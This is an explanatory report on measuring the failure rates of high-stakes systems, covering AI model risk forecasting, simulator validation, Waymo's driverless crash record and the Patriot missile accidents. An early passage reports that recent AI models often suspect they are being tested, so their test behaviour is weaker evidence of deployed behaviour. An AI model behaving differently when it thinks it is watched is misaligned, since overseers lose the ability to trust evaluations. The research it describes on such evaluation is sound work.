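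The method also assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same mix. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that the forecast may be wrong if real use includes a rare kind of input missing from the test. It proposes training models so that their risks follow a more predictable pattern, and reports much more accurate forecasts with little or no loss of safety. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports good forecasts for unseen prompts, but under easier conditions. It split one pool of 7,725 prompts, many of them paraphrases of each other, and used 30% to forecast the other 70%.

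Researchers can also make failures more common on purpose and correct for it afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, and an altered version has a 1-in-100 chance. A thousand samples from the altered model would contain about ten such answers. Counting each as one ten-thousandth of a failure recovers the original rate, which would otherwise take millions of samples to estimate. This works only if the altered model produces the same kinds of failure as the original. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers also have to specify which distribution of text the probability refers to. Provoking severe failures from an agent with access to real tools could also be dangerous.

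Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so their behavior in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a way to make tests more like ordinary use. The researchers take real conversations that people had with an older OpenAI model, remove its reply and have the new model reply instead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they used about 1.3 million conversations to study four models, and for GPT-5.4 they fixed their forecasts before looking at data from real use. OpenAI says the method improved its estimates of how often models misbehave.

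Replays also have a limit. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, behaviour just below that threshold would occur about 5,000 times a day.

### When simulated exposure can count towards a record

A simulation that is very good at finding faults may still be bad at estimating how often they will occur. In *TeraSim*, a traffic simulator built from data on real driving, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) make dangerous behaviour by other road users more common, then correct for this when they calculate a crash rate. They say this makes the estimate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

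In one simulated run, the open-source driving program Autoware braked to a stop for a car that had cut in, then pulled away so slowly that the car behind hit it. Engineers can work on that fault without knowing how often it would cause a crash on real roads, but an estimate of the crash rate needs more evidence. Over about 6,000 runs, Autoware crashed once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave it perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so this figure leaves out any crashes caused by failing to see something. Sun and colleagues say the result validates the simulator's ability to estimate crash rates, but they don't compare it with the record of real cars running Autoware.

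GAO compared the old Aegis radar's test results on land and at sea, and found that the land simulations had not forecast how well ships would hit targets at sea. The Navy had argued that land tests of the new radar should agree with its results at sea because land tests of the old one had. The Pentagon's operational testing office had also told Congress that there was an "excellent correlation" between the old radar's land and sea results.

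To count simulated exposure, an assessor needs a comparison like GAO's for the specific failure being assessed, because a simulator that predicts minor collisions well may still be wrong about fatal ones. Developers should commit to their forecasts before the real results arrive, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, because anyone can adjust a simulator until it matches old data. The simulated system needs the same software and sensors as the real one, and dangerous situations must be as common in the simulation as in real use, or more common by a known amount.

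Doubt about a simulator limits what any number of simulated miles can show. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a simulator represents real roads and thinks its results would mean nothing if it didn't. In the worst case, even a billion simulated miles without a death can't raise the assessor's confidence in the car above 95%. Hardly any developer will have enough real deaths to check a simulator's predictions of deaths directly. Until developers have a suitable comparison between the simulator and real roads, they should report simulated miles separately from road miles.

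### Testing earlier and more often

Auditors have been recommending earlier tests for decades. GAO's *Navy Weapons Testing* (1989) urged the Pentagon to begin operational testing as early as possible.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) calls for testers to help plan a programme from the start, test in repeated cycles with user feedback throughout, and use digital twins, which are virtual copies of a weapon. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgently needed equipment included some of these practices, but the policies that govern most weapons spending largely did not. The Pentagon, which had ordered cuts to its operational testing office that May, agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Digital twins could make testing much faster, but the Moorestown results are a good reason to validate them as strictly as any other simulation.

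The National Academies want testing of AI systems to continue during operation. Red-teamers would pass the weaknesses they find to the testers, monitors would watch for falling performance, and developers would use operational data to retrain models. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend repeating tests over time, since databases and software tools change even when the agent does not. They would require more reliability from agents that act without human review. An agent that gets 90% of tasks right and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but it could be unacceptable working without that review.

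Developers can be closely involved early on, but they shouldn't help in the final tests. During the Army's operational test of the Aquila drone, a contractor's technician entered the crew area uninvited and advised the crew mid-mission, according to GAO. That kind of help could save weeks in a developmental test, but in an operational test it hides what soldiers will face when the technician isn't there.

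## What the road records of driverless cars show

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has the best-documented record of any high-stakes AI system in public use. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company's safety data. Federal regulators require companies like Waymo to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can calculate how often its cars crash.

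### From supervised tests to driverless service

In its early road tests, Waymo had trained operators behind the wheel. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven this way, which were enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but not in the rate of severe ones. An operator may also prevent a crash that the car would have had alone. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) leaves out crashes with an operator at the wheel because it is hard to separate what the car did from what the person did.

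Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began a limited service in Austin in 2024. These dates come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. The study it summarizes, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reports that Waymo's cars drove 9.1 million driverless miles in 2023, about ten times as many as in the previous three years combined, and 40 million in 2024.

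Under Bishop and colleagues' staged-deployment formula, an operator must already be 93% confident that a system has no dangerous faults to be 95% confident of a tenfold expansion without a mishap. Waymo's short driverless record alone could not have justified its growth in 2023. Most of the confidence had to come from simulation, supervised driving and other tests.

The first 7.1 million driverless miles, up to October 2023, gave a promising but imprecise result. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, found 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 55% fewer crashes reported to police than human drivers would have had. The injury result rests on about 4 crashes where human drivers would have had 20, so the true reduction could have been anywhere from about 49% to 95%. An earlier version of the paper put the injury reduction at 85%, a difference of one crash.

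By 56.7 million miles there were enough crashes to compare them by type, as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) did for eleven groups. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The same pattern appears in Waymo's data for 271.3 million miles:

| Crashes with any injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
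|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes fell less than any other type, probably because the driver behind causes most of them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

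### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo takes its crash counts from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. It counts crashes, regardless of fault, in which its car had nobody in the driver's seat, was not parked, and made contact with something.

The human benchmark comes from crashes reported to police in the same counties and from official estimates of how far people drive there. Waymo excludes freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars from the benchmark. It also counts each vehicle in a crash separately. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Comparing a fleet's crashes per mile with the one-in-200 figure would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

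Waymo then adjusts for location, because its cars drive much of the time in busy areas where people crash more often. It weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. The benchmark for serious-injury crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so a single national average would be misleading for both.

Police also never hear about many crashes by human drivers. NHTSA researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so every 68 in police records stand for about 100. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes accordingly, to 3.77 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own cars. That is a reduction of 82%, and it would be about 74% without the correction. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or for crashes that set off airbags.

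Finally, Waymo calculates a 95% confidence interval for each rate. The interval's width depends mostly on how many crashes Waymo has had, because the human data cover billions of miles.

### Serious injuries and deaths

Waymo reports that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. Those figures imply about 58 such crashes for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. A count of 3 would not be very surprising if Waymo's true average over that distance were anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

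Results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the 8.6 million miles it drove there. A car no safer than a human driver would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it counted could have been fatal, but it leaves out crashes whose severity it has not yet confirmed from a police report. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on cars of this type, from any company, between July 2021 and December 2024.

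Human drivers in the study areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in roughly 6 over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The human rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash on surface streets, so it isn't comparable with the national figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table treats the human rates as exact and includes both extremes for Waymo's fatal crashes.

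| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 79% to 85% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 77% to 85% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Death, if Waymo had none | 6 | 0 | 38% to 100% fewer |
| Death, if Waymo had three | 6 | 3 | 90% fewer to 47% more |

Zero fatal crashes would already be good evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers, but three would not, even if other drivers had caused all of them. The expected figure of 6 may also be too high for the streets Waymo drives on. About 20% of the human crashes in the IIHS data happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's crashes did.

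Waymo's total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed for a car with no deaths, but it spans many versions of the software. Jang (2026) argues in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that insurers should treat each release as a change in the risk they are covering. Waymo pools its releases because dividing the miles among them would leave too few crashes in each group. Over 50 million miles, human drivers would have about 11 serious crashes and only one fatal one. If a version of the software that had driven that far doubled the risk of death, the increase could easily go unnoticed.

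Waymo also has indirect evidence about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, since the software doesn't drive drunk or speed. But the reconstructions include only crashes caused by human mistakes, and a driverless car might kill someone by making a mistake that no person would.

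### Checks by outside researchers

Waymo files the crash reports, supplies the mileage and employs the researchers who designed the comparison, which is a reason for caution. However, Waymo publishes the data behind its figures, and NHTSA can investigate inconsistent reports.

Teoh and colleagues instead asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to police. They reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, removed those that were not really crashes, happened off public roads or occurred under manual control, and read the descriptions of the remaining 736. They judged 22% to be at least possibly reportable, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over 50 million miles.

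The driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% with an interval of 60% to 75%. The comparison does not correct for human crashes that never reached the police. Two of the study's researchers had earlier written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers, but their judgements about individual crashes were their own.

The 68% reduction still depends on the mileage Waymo reported. If its cars were really no safer than human drivers, Waymo would have had to report about three times as many miles as it drove to produce that figure, so a small error could not explain it. Waymo's descriptions of its crashes are a bigger concern, because they can influence how readers assign responsibility.

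*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives some evidence of this. Jang used a language model to classify crashes by type, based on descriptions from all driverless-car companies. In 26 crashes, the coded contact data indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model reached the same conclusion from the company's description in only 7. When Jang used the coded data instead, automated cars were still the striking vehicle in rear-end crashes far less often than human-driven cars, so the companies' wording doesn't explain that result.

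Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes. These results agree with Waymo's large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, but they can't show that driverless cars crash less often overall, because doubling the number of crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged.

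### Which human drivers to compare with

The same Waymo crash count can give different results depending on the human crash rate it is compared with. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was 35% lower than the human rate, at 1.56 crashes per million miles compared with 2.4. Their human rate covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city. Kusano and colleagues used San Francisco County alone and got a human rate of 5.86, which would make Waymo's 1.56 a reduction of about 73%. The county better matches where the cars drove, though the two studies also covered different years and types of vehicle.

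Average human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A comparison with that average can show that Waymo's cars crash less often than the drivers around them, but a careful, sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard. Nobody has good data on how many miles such people drive, but insurance claims allow a comparison with newer cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of vehicles, and 86% and 90% fewer than recent models. Newer safety equipment in Waymo's cars therefore explains little of the difference.

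### Empty cars

A driverless car may be empty on its way to a passenger or a depot, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Empty cars lower the injury rate because fewer people are there to be hurt, even if the car drives no better than a human.

Jang estimated the size of this effect across all companies. Among the crashes compared for severity, someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the driverless figure to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. This correction is approximate because trips with passengers may also differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

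Empty seats can't explain most of Waymo's overall result. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set them off were also down 82%.

Whether robotaxis reduce injuries across a city depends on what they replace. A robotaxi with 18% of the human injury rate could drive five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced and still reduce injuries. If its passengers would otherwise have taken a train, every mile it drove would add some risk of a road crash.

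### Easier roads and limited mileage

Waymo's cars drive only in areas the company has chosen and mapped. At the time of the 7.1-million-mile study, they used roads with speed limits up to 50 mph and did not drive in thick fog, heavy rain or blowing sand. Human drivers can't be so selective, which gives Waymo an advantage when crash rates are compared. Limiting the comparison to the same counties and excluding freeways removes much of this advantage. Weather probably explains little of the rest, since only about 5% of human crashes in the IIHS data happened on wet roads.

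The comparison may understate Waymo's safety because its cars may drive more at night, when crash rates are generally higher. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. There are no public mileage figures by hour to check whether Waymo drives more at night.

Waymo has driven enough miles to establish that it has a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers. Critics also point out that human drivers covered 222 billion miles in the IIHS study while Waymo covered 50 million, but Waymo is right that this ratio hardly matters. If 30% of all students fail, one failure in a class of 20 is surprisingly few, whether the 30% came from a thousand students or a hundred thousand.

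The objection is stronger for conditions its cars have rarely or never driven in. None of the cities where they operate gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about how they drive in it.

### The freeway suspension of November 2026

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. That month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a new type of vehicle and wider operating areas, including San Diego and Sacramento, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. By November 2026, Waymo allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

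That month, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. The ban covers both passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

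Similar incidents had already happened on 18 May. The DMV imposed restrictions, and Waymo made corrections and in June recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop them from driving into highway construction zones. The November incidents suggest that these measures were not enough.

None of this contradicts the 82% reduction in injury crashes, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a useful comparison there. Freeways have higher speeds, fewer places to stop, and construction crews working close to traffic, so even 271.3 million miles elsewhere provide little evidence of how the software will handle a closed freeway lane.

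A crash count would not have shown the problem either, because the November incidents were near misses that, according to Waymo, caused no collisions or injuries. Three cars entered the same closure, which suggests a shared fault. Such a fault could endanger many people before the fleet's average crash rate changed much.

The DMV was probably right to act before anyone was hurt, because workers were exposed and an earlier correction had failed. The ban may still reduce safety, since some passengers will take human-driven cars on the freeway instead. Nobody can say how large that effect is without comparing driverless and human-driven cars on freeways, and Waymo can't collect more driverless freeway miles in California until the ban ends.

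### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless cars on many of the same San Francisco streets as Waymo. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit and thrown into its path, probably making their injuries worse. Cruise stopped driverless operation that month and lost its California permits to test driverless cars and to carry passengers in them. NHTSA later found that Cruise had not fully reported the crash.

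There were already signs that Cruise's record was worse than Waymo's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's in San Francisco, based on about 750,000 Cruise miles and 1 million Waymo miles. In the IIHS data for 2023, Cruise had 38 driverless crashes that people might have reported to police, and Waymo had 16. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because the company had not published suitable mileage data.

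The incomplete report damaged Cruise's record more than another crash would have. An assessor can add a crash to the total and recalculate the rate, but once a company has left out important facts about a serious crash, the assessor also has to ask what is missing from its other reports. Waymo's good results could not have reassured anyone about Cruise, because the two companies had different software, staff and procedures.

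Tesla's robotaxi service still used human drivers in November 2025, according to eWeek, so its miles up to then should be grouped with Waymo's supervised miles, not Waymo's driverless ones. An analysis for the California State Assembly, covering testing up to that month, describes Waymo as the only company with a permit to deploy driverless cars in the state. When IIHS released its study in July 2026, Waymo was still the only company that published driverless mileage.

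Tesla's crash reports alone can't show whether its robotaxis are safer than human drivers or Waymo's robotaxis. Ten crashes would be an excellent record over 50 million miles and a poor one over 500,000. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and location, and to list supervised and driverless miles separately.

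## What investigations of the Patriot missile accidents found

A fleet record like Waymo's can show how often a system fails, but engineers also need to know why. Armies use most weapons in combat too rarely to build such a record, so much of the evidence comes from investigating individual accidents. The US Army's Patriot, a mobile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has been investigated many times. In 1991 it failed to fire at a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, and in 2003 it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

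### The clock error at Dhahran

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the 1991 failure to the way the Patriot's computer kept time. When the radar detected a possible missile, the computer used the missile's speed and the time to predict where it would appear next. The radar then looked only in that area, known as the range gate. The clock counted tenths of a second from the last restart, and the computer lost a little precision when it converted the count for its calculations. This error grew the longer the system ran.

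| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, a Patriot battery's radar would search the wrong part of the sky. On 25 February 1991, the battery protecting the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours. It did not engage an Iraqi Scud, which hit an Army barracks.

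The Patriot's designers expected it to move around Europe, spend only a few hours at each site, and shoot at Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and defended against much faster ballistic missiles. A good record from short runs would have been misleading. After 1,000 eight-hour runs without a failure, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 2,700 hours, yet any battery left on for 100 hours would have lost its targets.

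The Army learned of the error two weeks before the attack. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February the recordings showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of operation. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices would shut the system down. The Army's Patriot office released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Officials assumed that nobody ran a battery long enough to lose a target. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

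Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so an instruction to restart every few hours would have let the battery track the Scud, though the Patriot might still have missed. A congressional investigation found that Patriots had shot down no more than 4 of 47 Scuds, while President George H. W. Bush had said 41 of 42, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

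### Three friendly-fire incidents in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sent a coded query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

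The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributory factors. The descending Tornado met the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which covered types used worldwide but could have been limited to the threat from Iraq. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

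The ministry says the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley says they had less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, led a review of the shootdowns. According to FlightGlobal, the newly trained operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and their unit had engaged a real ballistic missile the day before. The ministry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the threat had been real. US investigators found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

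On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar, but nobody was hurt, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. UPI (2003) cites a Washington Post report that the Patriot's crew had taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode.

After the Tornado's loss, a British commander assured aircrews there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement". On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how a precaution taken after the Tornado accident contributed. Units had put their launchers on standby so that the computer could stay in automatic mode without firing. Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. *Machine Failing* explains that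 when neighbouring Patriots follow the same aircraft, their pulses can create such "ghost tracks". An officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile.

A 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, gives a different account, in which the Patriot recommended firing and an operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". A clearer warning that the system was in automatic mode might have stopped the officer in Hawley's account, but it would not have made an operator question a false track.

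### How often the Patriot engaged friendly aircraft

Hawley's 2007 report for the Army Research Laboratory puts the friendly-fire rate at 18%, because 2 of 11 engagements by US Patriots hit friendly aircraft and the other nine hit ballistic missiles. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, puts it at 25%, or 3 of 12. The extra case is probably the F-16, which Ding includes even though the Patriot did not fire. The 18% figure is therefore the better estimate of how often a Patriot engagement was a mistaken shootdown.

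Both rates are very uncertain because there were so few engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also reports 41,000 coalition flights, which makes it possible to calculate a rate per flight.

| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft shot down, per engagement | 2 of 11 | 18% | 2% to 52% |
| Friendly-fire incidents, counting the F-16 as an engagement | 3 of 12 | 25% | 5% to 57% |
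| Friendly aircraft shot down, per coalition flight | 2 of 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700 |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if conditions stayed the same, but units changed their procedures after the first shootdown. Many of the 41,000 flights may also never have come within range of a Patriot.

The 18% depends heavily on how few missiles Iraq fired. If Patriots had shot down 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements, but the danger to each friendly aircraft would have been the same. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very low chance of error on each one could lead to a shootdown.

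### Why 19 years of service did not prepare the Patriot for Iraq

The Army had fielded the Patriot in 1984, but little of its use before 2003 resembled the conditions over Iraq that year. Engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less for it to misidentify. The Army at first told crews not to use this mode. In 1991, crews switched it on because Scuds flew too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement.

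The Patriot's apparent success made the Army overconfident. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". If the congressional estimate of four Scuds is closer to the truth than Bush's 41, much of this trust came from a false record. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. Operators trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

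For the 2003 invasion, the US and its allies deployed about 60 Patriot units and prepared for heavy missile attacks. The units engaged only nine missiles, while many friendly aircraft were in the air. John Pike, a defence analyst, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never trained with so many batteries and other radars close together.

The Army had some relevant evidence. UPI describes a 1988 exercise in which Patriots "fired on" 50% of the friendly jets that strayed into their zones while IFF and radio were jammed, compared with 6% when IFF was working. In a later simulation, waiting 60 seconds before firing reduced friendly fire by 86% without letting through any more hostile aircraft. Waiting would have been useful for unidentified aircraft, but in 2003 the computer labelled both aircraft as missiles, and a crew that believes a missile is coming may not have 60 seconds.

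Operational tests had also found that the Patriot misclassified targets. According to Hawley, engineers never fully fixed the problem, and the Army did not include it in crew training.

### Complexity, training or acquisition?

Normal accidents theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, fits the F/A-18 shootdown best. Interference between radars produced a false missile, and a safety precaution created a new way to fire by mistake. Hawley also calls the 2003 shootdowns normal accidents. But the theory does not explain Dhahran well, because the Army understood the clock error and had a correction. It also does not explain IFF's poor performance, which many training exercises had already revealed. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

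There is strong evidence that poor training and organisation contributed to the accidents. The Army's own board of inquiry, quoted by Hawley, criticised "rote drills" and considered the Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what would follow. The Army also discouraged its crews from doubting the equipment, and high reliability theory predicts trouble in organisations that do this.

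Ding objects that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. This is a good defence of the crew that fired at the Tornado, although the ministry's finding about delay suggests that a more sceptical crew might have saved the aircraft. The objection is less convincing as a defence of the commanders, who had spent years deciding what crews should practise.

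Ding puts more weight on how the Army bought the software. Under a 1985 modernisation contract, Raytheon followed a "waterfall" process, which runs in sequence from requirements through design to testing. Soldiers' feedback came too late to change the basic design. This helps explain why known classification problems survived, and why the automatic mode gave operators so few chances to intervene. Hawley told Ding that an early control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. The failure at Dhahran also fits this argument, because the software office did not know how long crews kept their Patriot batteries running.

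But better software development could not have supplied the radio equipment missing from the battery that shot down the Tornado, or repaired the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system. British investigators also found that planners had not properly considered the Patriots' positions when they set return routes. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the 1991 conflict, using information from the field. It wrote the clock correction within days but failed to deliver it in time or give crews a usable warning.

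Acquisition and training are difficult to separate because engineers and trainers needed to act on the same test results. When the Army later tested upgraded software, incidents like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". This suggests that the upgrade was not enough, but the crews were also poorly trained, so it was impossible to tell from the test how much of the problem remained in the software.

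The Army has since changed how crews fire the Patriot. *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, in Armed Forces Journal, describes a "Weapon Safe" setting that prevents the system from firing until an operator agrees. According to Brookings, Army rules now require crews to engage aircraft manually, but crews typically use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. The manual-engagement rule alone would not have saved either aircraft in 2003, because the computer had labelled both as missiles.

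### The Kabul airlift

Ding contrasts these accidents with the American evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. Planners scheduled flights with a tool from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops software in short cycles and revises it with users. Kessel Run replaced a programme that still had little contact with users a decade after setting its requirements.

The airlift moved more than 120,000 people in 17 days. There were more flights than the software's designers had planned for, and the software began to fail intermittently. Within 12 hours, engineers made several repairs, testing changes on a separate system and consulting users in the air operations centre.

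This is good evidence that close contact with users helps engineers fix software quickly, but weaker evidence that it prevents accidents, since the software did fail and nobody knows how the older approach would have performed under the same load. Ding notes that a mishap might have left an aircraft without refuelling support and forced it to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. That is serious, but the stakes were different from those facing a Patriot crew with a minute to fire, and planners had more time to notice and correct a mistake. Ding also accepts that one mission is limited evidence, and that a process without detailed requirements may be unsuitable for nuclear command and control.

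### The limits of accident investigations

Investigators can work out how a failure happened without learning how likely it was. Hawley's review examined the two shootdowns, but crews from the same Army training system also made nine successful engagements and let thousands of friendly aircraft pass. To estimate how much poor training raised the risk, a researcher would need to compare well-trained and poorly trained crews on similar radar tracks, including cases in which nobody fired.

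Investigators also know which signal mattered, while the crew saw it among many others. The Army board recommended reprimanding the officer involved in the F/A-18 shootdown for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. US Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database.

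A warning written before an accident is stronger evidence than an explanation written afterwards. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence, and one of the Army's investigators later said it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". But Hawley says researchers in the field can predict what kinds of error people will make much better than how many they will make or when.

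Some causes get less attention because of who investigates. Ding argues that the military officers who staff accident boards tend to avoid examining the design process, because it could implicate senior procurement officials. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes shootdown never mentions RCA, which built Aegis. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified, which makes outside checks harder. Its public summary says that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes".

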